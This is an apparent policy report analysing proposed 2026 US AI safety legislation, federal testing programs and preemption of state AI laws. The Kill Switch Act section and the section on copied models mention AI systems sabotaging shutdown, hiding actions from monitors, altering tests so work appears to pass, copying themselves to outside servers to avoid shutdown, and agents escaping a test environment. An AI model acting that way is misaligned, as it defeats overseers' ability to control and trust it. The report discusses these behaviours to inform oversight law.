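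In a hypothetical strong case, the Secretary orders the company on day 16 not to run the model on any computer connected to the internet. The company has until day 26 to request a hearing and might not get a decision until day 56. This provisional order expires on day 61 at the latest, so the Secretary must issue a final order by then to keep the restriction. A final order issued on day 61 will last until day 151, and the company can sue once the Secretary issues it.

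During this time, the company could serve its customers, train other models and study the dangerous one on isolated machines. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the company and all its competitors would already have had to stop training every model above the threshold.

None of these steps would have prevented the break-in. The bill requires safety plans to cover protecting a model from theft but does not specifically mention keeping it inside its test environment. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had supported the June draft, asked for new containment language and a September markup (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). But the House left Washington on September 16. The next day, Obernolte said he hoped for a November hearing, after which the pieces of the original package could be combined for a December floor vote.

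### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on July 23. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office presents it as a response to the Hugging Face attack and to the government's improvised action against Anthropic's models. But the bill's text is stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules on shutting down AI systems. A company would have to be able to stop a system from producing output, cut off all its users, suspend particular users and shut the system down completely. The requirement would cover companies that offer AI through a hosted service or programming interface and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Developing the system must also have taken more than $100 million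 worth of computing power. The department would update these definitions every year.

Most large developers can presumably do much of this already. Anthropic's models went offline in June when the government intervened. It is harder to slow or restrict a system without cutting off everyone who depends on it, including hospitals and banks. The department would have to consider requiring intermediate steps, such as disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. Lieu complained that in June the government had no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world".

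The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. First, however, the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
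- a system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a system is in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind of incident requires harm. Under the Kill Switch Act, a model that hid its actions from a monitor could trigger an order even if it had hurt nobody, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require a risk of catastrophe. But the Kill Switch Act would not let the government act before an incident, however dangerous a model appeared. If a model had caused no incident but could help someone build a biological weapon, the Secretary of Commerce could stop it under the FRONTIER Act, but the Secretary of Homeland Security could not stop it under the Kill Switch Act.

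The fourth kind of incident is very broad. If a coding agent is told to fix a program but instead alters the tests so that the program appears to work, it has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The 44 incidents that METR documented suggest that this is fairly common. The Secretary's response would have to be "proportionate", so a faked test would be unlikely to lead to a national shutdown. But companies would have to report each covered incident within 15 days, and the department could receive so many trivial reports that it overlooked a serious one.

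A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would have to wait for a final order. But the bill sets no end date for a shutdown order. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports maximum fines of $2 million a day for lacking the required controls and $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

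The bill's biggest drafting problem is its exception for tests. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its flaws, and a company should not have to report every flaw it finds this way. But the Hugging Face attack began during a test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have covered it. The government could reply that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court could rule for either side. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence saying that the exception ends when a system reaches the outside world.

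The two bills also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, another law could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only if that law expressly referred to the act's emergency section. The Kill Switch Act does not refer to it. If Congress passed both bills as written, a company could argue that a Homeland Security order based on such a risk was unenforceable.

### Copied and openly released models

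A model is easiest to shut down when it runs only on computers its developer controls. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run it. Some companies keep their weights secret, while others publish them so that anyone can download and adapt the model.

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights and 5,000 people download them before the model turns out to be dangerous. The government could order the company to shut down its service and remove the weights, but the 5,000 copies would keep working. Some copies would probably be in other countries, and many of the 5,000 owners would be impossible to identify.

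The Kill Switch Act mostly does not address this problem. A developer that only published weights would probably not be a covered company, because the definition requires a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. A large cloud company that earned enough from hosting the same model would have to be able to switch off its own copies. The department would consider how companies release weights when it updated the definitions, but changing them would not give a developer back control over weights it had already released.

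Lieu has emphasized closed models. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), which his office published in August, he says that "advanced closed-weight models" are already hacking other companies without authorization. That is a good reason to begin with closed models, but focusing on them does not help with an open model that later acquires the same abilities.

The FRONTIER Act would be more useful before a release. It treats publishing weights as a significant change to a model, so the developer would have to publish its risk assessments by the time it released the weights. The Secretary of Commerce could also block the release if the risk met the emergency standard. After a release, an order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the model.

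Copying is also a problem for closed models. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which supports the Kill Switch Act, said advanced models in controlled tests had tried to copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown. If a model did this outside a test, the copy could keep running after the developer switched off the original. The Kill Switch Act treats a model's unauthorized access to its own weights as a loss of control, so the government could step in before the model copied them elsewhere.

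That would depend on someone noticing the problem in time. Even with an excellent kill switch in July, OpenAI could still have gone a week without using it. The bill requires companies to be able to stop a system, but not to monitor for signs that they should.

### Supporters, critics and Trahan's revision

Several groups that had disliked the June draft welcomed the FRONTIER Act. *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Bullock still saw flaws and thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". In late August, the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had criticized the draft, also backed the bill, according to Capitol Releases.

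One reason for the change was faster reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the deadline for reporting incidents had fallen from 15 days to 72 hours, and some incidents would count even if they caused no harm. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) also liked that the bill does not write today's technical safety standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. But that flexibility means much of the bill's strength would depend on the under secretary who writes the rules.

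Industry also had reasons to like it. Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said both large AI developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and third-party auditing, Saxena reported. Private firms would do the verification, and AI companies would not need government approval before each release. AI companies would also have to follow only one set of rules on catastrophic risk.

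The remaining critics objected most to that last benefit. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the override is aimed at safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The override has no delayed start, but companies would have up to a year to publish their federal safety plans and longer to hire a verifier. They might therefore be free of both state and federal rules for at least several months. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

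*Congress moves at tech pace* raises a related problem. If a court struck down the federal disclosure rules, perhaps on free speech grounds, the override could remain in force with nothing to replace the state laws. Under the June draft, states would at least have regained their powers after three years.

ARI also criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no channel to report violations. An employee could use the system that lets the public report safety incidents confidentially. But unlike the June draft, the bill would not protect that employee from being fired.

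Obernolte and Trahan, the bill's authors, were still working together on October 1, when they issued a joint statement. By November 18 the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill that month and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

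Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal law. If federal law required companies to report an incident within 72 hours, for example, a state could still demand a report within 24 hours. The revision would also require companies to report more kinds of incidents and add disclosure and audit requirements for self-improving AI.

The change to the override would answer most of the critics' objections. A delay in the federal rules would matter less if stronger state laws stayed in force. But the change would also remove much of what companies and Republicans stood to gain from the bill. When Obernolte introduced it, his office said it would create "a uniform national standard" and prevent a patchwork of state rules. Under Trahan's revision, a company could again face different requirements in every state that went further than Congress.

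Trahan may need Obernolte's support less in January, when Democrats take over the House, though Trump could still veto the bill. On November 19 she released a summary of her updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Lieu, who had wanted the Kill Switch Act to pass in 2026, also planned to try again in the new Congress. Moran, the Republican sponsor, had by then become a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, with more than two dozen members from both parties.

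## The Senate's attempts at a bipartisan safety bill

On the morning of September 29, 2026, news broke that Senate talks between Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on an AI safety bill had stalled. The same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different safety bill, and Cruz objected. A third bill, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced exactly a year earlier, had still not received a vote.

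Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so any contested bill needed at least seven Democrats to reach 60 votes. Senators from both parties agreed that government experts should examine the most powerful models, but disagreed about whether a company could refuse.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938) would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing, according to the section-by-section summary on Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to legislation. The bill covers systems whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's 2023 reporting rule. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it, so the threshold could go out of date more easily than the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, which is adjusted annually.

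The Department of Energy is a plausible choice because it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has supercomputers and scientists with security clearances. It would have 90 days to set up the program. Its staff would run standardized and classified tests, including attempts to trick models into ignoring their safety rules, and would use outside assessors where feasible. The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights. It would then give the company a formal report on the risks it had found and how to reduce them.

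A company that refused to take part or withheld information could not deploy its model. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, whereas the FRONTIER Act makes that amount the maximum for most violations.

According to Congress Docket, a company would have to participate in the tests and hand over what the department requests, but its model would not have to pass. If the testers found that a new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, they would warn the company and recommend safeguards, but a company that had cooperated fully could apparently still release the model the next day. It would take a large legal risk by doing so, because the government's warning would be powerful evidence in any later lawsuit.

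Congress Docket summarizes the bill's definition of superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, performs at a superhuman level across domains and might modify itself to escape human control. An AI apparently needs all three characteristics, so one that outperformed every human expert but could not modify itself would not qualify, though it would under the Sanders-Casar bill. Vagueness matters less in Hawley and Blumenthal's definition because it mainly sets what the department would study, whereas Sanders and Casar would use theirs to decide who goes to prison.

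The Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. The recommendation would cover subjects such as licensing and the monitoring of computing hardware. The program would also propose options for government control, up to and including nationalization. It would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

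This schedule is the best argument for the bill. If Congress had passed it within two months of its introduction in September 2025, members would have had the department's recommendations by late November 2026. That would have made it much harder for Mike Johnson to complain that nobody knew what AI regulation should look like.

The program might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The bill treats a model as deployed when the developer gives someone outside the company access to it, and OpenAI had not done that with the model behind the attack. The broader duty to cooperate with testing might have covered that model if OpenAI was developing it for commercial use, but federal testers would also have had to ask for it before July.

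In mid-September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938, but the leaders did not schedule one. The letter cited the summer's break-ins and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Johnson had just told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and Trump had called the danger a hoax, though neither was talking about S. 2938 in particular. Johnson also has no say over the Senate's calendar. Majority Leader John Thune could have tried to bring the bill to the floor, but he was working on his own bill.

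### What Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating

Thune and Klobuchar had introduced an earlier AI bill in 2023. The Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024, but it never got a vote in the full Senate. In 2026 they tried again with Cruz, who by then chaired the committee. This effort had an advantage no other AI bill had, because Thune, one of its authors, now decided which bills reached the floor. According to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026), he also knew the subject from chairing the Commerce Committee before he joined the party leadership.

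The senators did not publish a text, so descriptions of the bill come from them, aides and lobbyists. The details changed during negotiations. In early September, the bill targeted catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone carry out a nuclear or biological attack, according to the Hindustan Times reprint. By mid-September, negotiators were debating whether to impose a "duty of care", an obligation on developers to take reasonable precautions against harm, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

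Suppose the Secretary of Commerce suspects that a model a company is about to release could help someone make a dangerous virus. Under the version of the bill Reuters describes, the Secretary could ask the company to prove it had taken reasonable precautions, and could send government auditors to test the model. If the government still considered the model unsafe, it might be able to block the release through the federal courts, where the company could contest the decision. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. The same part of the bill would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

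Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". In ordinary negligence cases, judges often begin with what similar companies do, which would be a poor guide if every AI developer tested too little. But a court can find a whole industry careless. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, even though carrying them was not yet the general custom. A judge could treat AI testing the same way, but probably only after something had gone wrong.

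Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce acts first and a judge reviews the order weeks later. The Senate bill would have differed in an important way if it had required the government to go to court first, because companies would have had more protection against a mistaken or politically motivated order. This need not be slow, since a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. But the government would have had to persuade a judge who probably knew little about AI, often before anyone had been hurt.

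### From near agreement to standstill

Klobuchar said on July 30 that she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*, 2026). The senators were already planning a bill, then, when Jacob Coxon's resignation alarmed Congress in early September. Sources told the news site Semafor that the resignation was the main motive for the bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026). Klobuchar's promise in July makes that unlikely, though the resignation probably made the senators hurry.

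The bill's prospects looked good on September 10. Senators from both parties might introduce it as early as the following week, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026). People familiar with the negotiations considered it the only realistic chance of passing an AI safety law before the midterms. On September 9, OpenAI had emailed congressional offices, urging members to "act now", LaCasse writes.

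That same day, September 9, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had posted her concerns about the talks on X. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators' disagreement about how far the bill should go was public by September 11. The optimistic reports seem to have reflected the mood among the three negotiators more than the views of the Democrats whose votes they needed.

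Thune still hoped to reintroduce the bill soon. He talked to Klobuchar on the night of September 12, and two days later he told reporters that guardrails on frontier models "make sense to me", though he wanted a "light touch". By September 23 the senators had not reintroduced the bill, and Klobuchar was trying to recruit Cantwell and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, as co-sponsors. That day, Thune described two obstacles in an interview for *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026).

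One disagreement was over testing before release. The draft made testing voluntary, Thune said, and Democrats wanted it to be mandatory. A voluntary test would change little, because developers can already have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, examine their models under voluntary agreements. Thune's account is also hard to reconcile with the government auditors that Reuters had described eight days earlier. Perhaps the auditors would have become involved only after a release, or perhaps the negotiators had dropped them by the time Thune spoke.

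Klobuchar had described the bill differently, saying in September that it would *require* developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. If Thune's account of the draft was accurate, it lacked a requirement that its main Democratic author had presented as central. The negotiators therefore probably disagreed with each other as well as with Cantwell.

The other obstacle was whether the Commerce Department could write binding rules on AI. Cantwell wanted it to have that authority, while Thune worried that this could give the executive branch too much power. A law like this might last for decades and serve presidents of both parties, which may explain why a Democrat sought more power for Trump's Commerce Department and a Republican resisted. Without rulemaking power, the department could enforce only what Congress had written down, and Congress would have to pass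 a new law whenever the technology outgrew the old one. Agencies have needed explicit grants of authority more since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

Thune's worry is reasonable too. "Reasonable precautions" is vague, and an administration with the power to define it by rule could make it mean almost nothing or use it to punish a company it disliked. Congress could have limited that power instead of withholding it, for example by listing the risks the rules may address.

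AI companies may have caused a third problem. Punchbowl News reported that the senators had been close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to the financial news service Newsquawk. The disagreements reportedly concerned what companies would have to disclose publicly and whether the Commerce Department could seek court injunctions. Kight reports that Dario Amodei also discussed the bill with Thune by phone before publishing his September essay calling for slower development. Senators have good reason to consult a company that knows the technology, but if the Punchbowl report is right, Anthropic was able to delay a bill that would regulate it while publicly warning that AI was advancing too fast.

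On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that the two parties still had no agreement and that any markup would have to take place in the lame-duck session, adding, "I'm frustrated by that."

Cruz could have held a markup without an agreement. The Republican majority on the Commerce Committee could have approved a bill without Democratic votes, though the bill would then have failed on the Senate floor unless at least seven Democrats changed their minds. But a markup would have made the text public and forced both sides to vote on mandatory testing, and Cantwell could have offered her rulemaking proposal as an amendment. Instead, the senators kept negotiating in private, much as the Senate's 2023 working group had.

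The Democrats then began to act separately. In early October Cantwell released a framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. No bill from Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune appears to have followed by early December, and there is no sign that the committee held a lame-duck markup. The election gave Democrats 56 Senate seats from January, Lau and colleagues report, and Cantwell is in line to take over the committee from Cruz. She therefore had little reason to accept optional testing in December if she could write the first draft herself a month later.

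It was also unclear whether Trump would sign any bill. In mid-September he said that existing powers over technology companies were adequate. Thune told Kight that Trump was "not really dug in" and was reacting partly to public "paranoia and noise". Thune had discussed AI with Trump in private, but he also had an interest in making the bill look viable.

### Warner's request for unanimous consent

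Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, tried to get around the stalemate on the day Trump signed a voluntary accord with AI companies. With the Senate about to leave until after the election, Warner asked it to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 by unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

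The bill would reportedly create an AI Safety Board and give federal reviewers access to models 45 days before release. Warner had proposed a similar bill, S. 5061, in July. It would require developers to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency their weights at least 21 days before putting them on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. That is a tenth of the minimum in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and might be negligible for a large developer.

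The July bill set no computing threshold. In the text from Senator Warner's office (2026), a frontier model is one that performs very well, or "could be modified" to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Warner's bill would therefore cover a small biology model that could design dangerous viruses, even if it was trained with a hundredth of the computing power needed to fall under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. However, companies would have to judge their own models' abilities to know whether the law applied, and a careless company could make an honest mistake.

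For a company that releases a model every 90 days, a 45-day review would take up half the time between releases. But most developers already spend weeks testing a finished model, and federal reviewers could work at the same time. The longer period would give them a better chance of finding abilities the company had missed. Like any pre-release test, the review would have missed the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

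Cruz's objection was unsurprising. By Thune's account, Cruz was negotiating a bill that would let companies decline pre-release testing, while Warner was asking the Senate to make federal access compulsory without debate or amendments. If Cruz had agreed, his committee would also have lost its chance to rewrite Warner's bill. These are good reasons not to pass a complicated law in a few minutes, but weaker reasons to do nothing, since the committee had no markup planned.

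Warner's chances would have been poor even without Cruz, because Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, would presumably have objected to his bill. On September 16 Paul had objected when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent on the AI Emergency Button Act, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy's bill would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but the company would decide when to use it, so the bill gave the government much less power than either Warner's bill or Lieu and Moran's. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions.

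Paul objected to the bill's drafting, and a narrower definition of "advanced" might have satisfied him. In a markup, a senator could have proposed one and the committee could have voted on it. Under unanimous consent, however, a single objection blocks a bill even if an amendment could resolve it. On the floor, Paul offered to support a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, but Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay.

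On September 30, the day after blocking Warner's bill, Cruz also blocked a bill from fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Meanwhile, two other Warner bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate and went to the House, Belmore reports.

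Even if nobody had objected, Warner's bill would still have needed to pass the House, which had left until November 9, and then get Trump's signature. Realistically, the most Warner could have won on September 29 was Senate passage, which would have let the House take up the bill in the lame-duck session. That would have been a real achievement, because no other bill on frontier models had passed either chamber.

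Warner probably knew that someone would object, but the request had almost no downside and was the only way left to pass the bill before the recess. Breaking a filibuster would have taken several days of Senate time and 60 votes, which Warner did not have. The request also put a Republican on record as objecting five weeks before an election in which Warner's own seat was at stake. Cruz faced less electoral risk because he had won another six-year term in 2024. An objection defeats only the request, so Warner could ask again when the Senate returned. On October 1 he said he would keep pushing.

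## The dispute over overriding state AI laws

The FRONTIER Act, the June draft that preceded it, and Cruz and Klobuchar's unpublished bill would all have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. Anyone writing a federal safety bill has to deal with this issue, known as preemption. A valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. If Congress doesn't address preemption, courts decide which state laws conflict with the new federal law, and companies must obey the rest along with the federal rules.

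Many AI companies and Republican leaders want Congress to override state AI laws in return for their accepting federal safety rules. Many Democrats and some Republicans refuse to vote for a bill that includes an override. Since a contested bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, either group can block safety provisions that it might otherwise accept. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican who favors a national standard, predicted in March 2026 that preempting state laws would be "one of the most difficult things that we navigate", NEPM reported.

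### Four kinds of override, applied to California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier models, in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers, and a violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. It does not set a minimum standard of safety or let California block a release. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

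The broadest kind of override would cover nearly all state laws aimed at AI. Under the ten-year moratorium that Republicans proposed in 2025, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035. Republican-controlled Texas would have lost its rule requiring health care providers to disclose when they use AI to answer patients' questions.

A narrower override would cover only laws on how companies build models. A state could still punish an employer whose AI software discriminates against applicants, but it couldn't tell the developer how to train the model. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have imposed this kind of override for three years. Trahan's office said it would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, according to Saxena. The draft would probably have overridden SB 53 too. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)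 concluded that it could override all three states' frontier laws. California might have tried to save the report that companies publish at release by arguing that the draft left states in charge of what happens at or after a model's deployment, as Hendrix notes. A company would have replied that the report describes testing done earlier. The FRONTIER Act's override of disclosure, audit and incident-reporting rules would also remove most of SB 53, but probably not its whistleblower protections.

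Congress could instead override only state laws that conflict with federal ones. If a federal law required a company to keep a classified test result secret and a state law required the company to publish it, the company would have to follow the federal law. But if federal law allowed 72 hours to report an incident and a state allowed 24, the two usually wouldn't conflict, because a company could obey both by reporting within 24 hours. Almost all of SB 53 would survive. The main uncertainty is that courts sometimes also strike down state laws that obstruct a federal law's purpose. If Congress declared that its purpose was national uniformity, a company could argue that any additional state rule obstructed it.

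A federal minimum, or "floor", would mostly prevent that argument because Congress would expressly allow states to be stricter. Trahan proposed a floor in her November revision of the FRONTIER Act. The federal 72-hour reporting deadline would replace SB 53's 15-day deadline, but SB 53's 24-hour deadline for emergencies would remain. Laws that differ in kind would be harder to compare. If a state required fewer audits but gave auditors more access, somebody would have to decide which law was more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide.

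### The 99–1 vote and the defense bill

The first serious attempt to override state AI laws came in 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years. Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate. Republicans were using reconciliation, a budget procedure that opponents can't filibuster, which let them pass the bill with a simple majority. But provisions in such a bill must affect the budget, so the Senate version threatened to take federal funds from states that enforced AI rules (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*).

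Marsha Blackburn, whose state, Tennessee, had recently protected musicians against AI copies of their voices, briefly agreed to a five-year compromise. She then withdrew her support and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025.

That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Once Blackburn withdrew, the moratorium was almost certain to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. It also offered no federal safety rules in return. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, told Roll Call that the main objection had been that "you can't preempt something with nothing." The vote was a clear defeat for a freeze on state laws alone, but it did not settle whether senators would accept one in exchange for federal safety rules.

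In September, Cruz said the idea was "not at all dead". Supporters next tried to attach an override to the annual defense authorization act, which gave opponents a reason to threaten a bill that leaders badly wanted. The attempt failed, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* reports that House Republican leaders and the White House later considered adding an override to a package of children's online safety bills.

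The children's safety package had its own difficulty. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, told The Daily Signal that states should be able to go further on children's safety and that she would prefer "a floor rather than a ceiling". She also supported the June draft, which would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI. The two positions are consistent if states are better at responding to parents' complaints and Congress is better placed to regulate how models are trained.

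### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, Trump tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), the text of Executive Order 14365, justifies the move by arguing that a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups. It also claims that states increasingly require companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders and interfere with interstate commerce. The only law it singles out is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which it says may force models to give false answers.

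The president can't override a state law by order, so the order told federal agencies to sue states, withhold money from them and look for existing federal powers that might override their laws. In May 2026, the National Law Review described much of this work as stalled. Broadband Breakfast gave an update in late November.

| Measure | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state laws | January 10, 2026 | Formed in January; the department sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it before a ruling |
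| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Still incomplete in May |
| Conditions denying some broadband funds to listed states | March 11, 2026 | Depended on the Commerce list |
| Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Stalled in May |
| Federal Trade Commission statement on when federal law overrides state AI rules | March 11, 2026 | Proposed on July 1; still a proposal in late November |
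| Recommendation to Congress for a national law | None | Published on March 20 |

The order probably had more effect as a threat than as law. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued Colorado, and in May Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement for the state's AI law, based mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. The lawsuits don't fully explain the change, since Colorado had already postponed its law after complaints within the state.

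The White House also put pressure on Utah, a Republican state, over a bill that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the state House, had proposed it. In February the White House told a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters may have had other reasons for their choice, but opposing the White House on AI did not stop Fiefia from winning.

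SB 53 remained in force throughout. But the order directed the Commerce Department to identify laws whose reporting requirements might violate the First Amendment, and most of SB 53 consists of reporting requirements. A company or the Justice Department could still challenge the law on First Amendment grounds.

### The White House framework and the Blackburn draft

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on March 20, asked Congress to replace burdensome state AI laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard". States would keep their general laws against fraud and their powers to protect children and consumers. They could still decide where data centers go and how their own agencies use AI. But they could not regulate AI development or penalize a developer because someone else broke the law with its model.

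The administration offered little frontier safety regulation in return. It wanted national security agencies to have enough expertise to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers. But in the four-page document, it did not propose requiring companies to test those models or report incidents, and it opposed any new federal rulemaking body for AI. The proposal would almost certainly have stopped SB 53 from regulating AI development, with no federal equivalent to replace it.

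House Republican leaders quickly endorsed the framework. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said it would let the industry be "the Wild West", according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans push national AI framework to preempt states* reports that other House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act the same day to protect states' power to regulate AI.

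Two days earlier, Blackburn had released a draft that seemed from its name to support the president's plan. The initials of its official title, which begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance*, spell TRUMP AMERICA AI. In *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, 2026), the senator called for "one federal rulebook" and contrasted it with "AI amnesty".

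The text is much less favorable to AI companies than the White House framework. It would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, let people sue over defective AI systems and treat unauthorized use of copyrighted work in training as infringement. It also includes the mandatory Department of Energy testing program from Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

The draft would have little effect on state laws. It would preserve generally applicable laws, including those that address AI. Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026) notes that this was contrary to what Trump's order had led people to expect. States could also keep chatbot laws that protect users at least as well as the federal rules. An analysis on Mondaq, a legal news site, says the draft would override state laws only where they conflict with it.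 SB 53 would therefore probably survive, because a company could publish a safety plan for California and also submit its model to federal testing.

Blackburn had earlier considered a broader override. *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, summarizes an earlier version that would have required large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks and report to the Department of Homeland Security. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate how those companies manage such risks, which would have overridden most of SB 53. The March text contains neither those requirements nor the limit on states. It was still a discussion draft in June. The industry, understandably, did not rush to support it, since it would have given companies new federal duties and liability while leaving most state laws in place.

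### One national rule or many state rules

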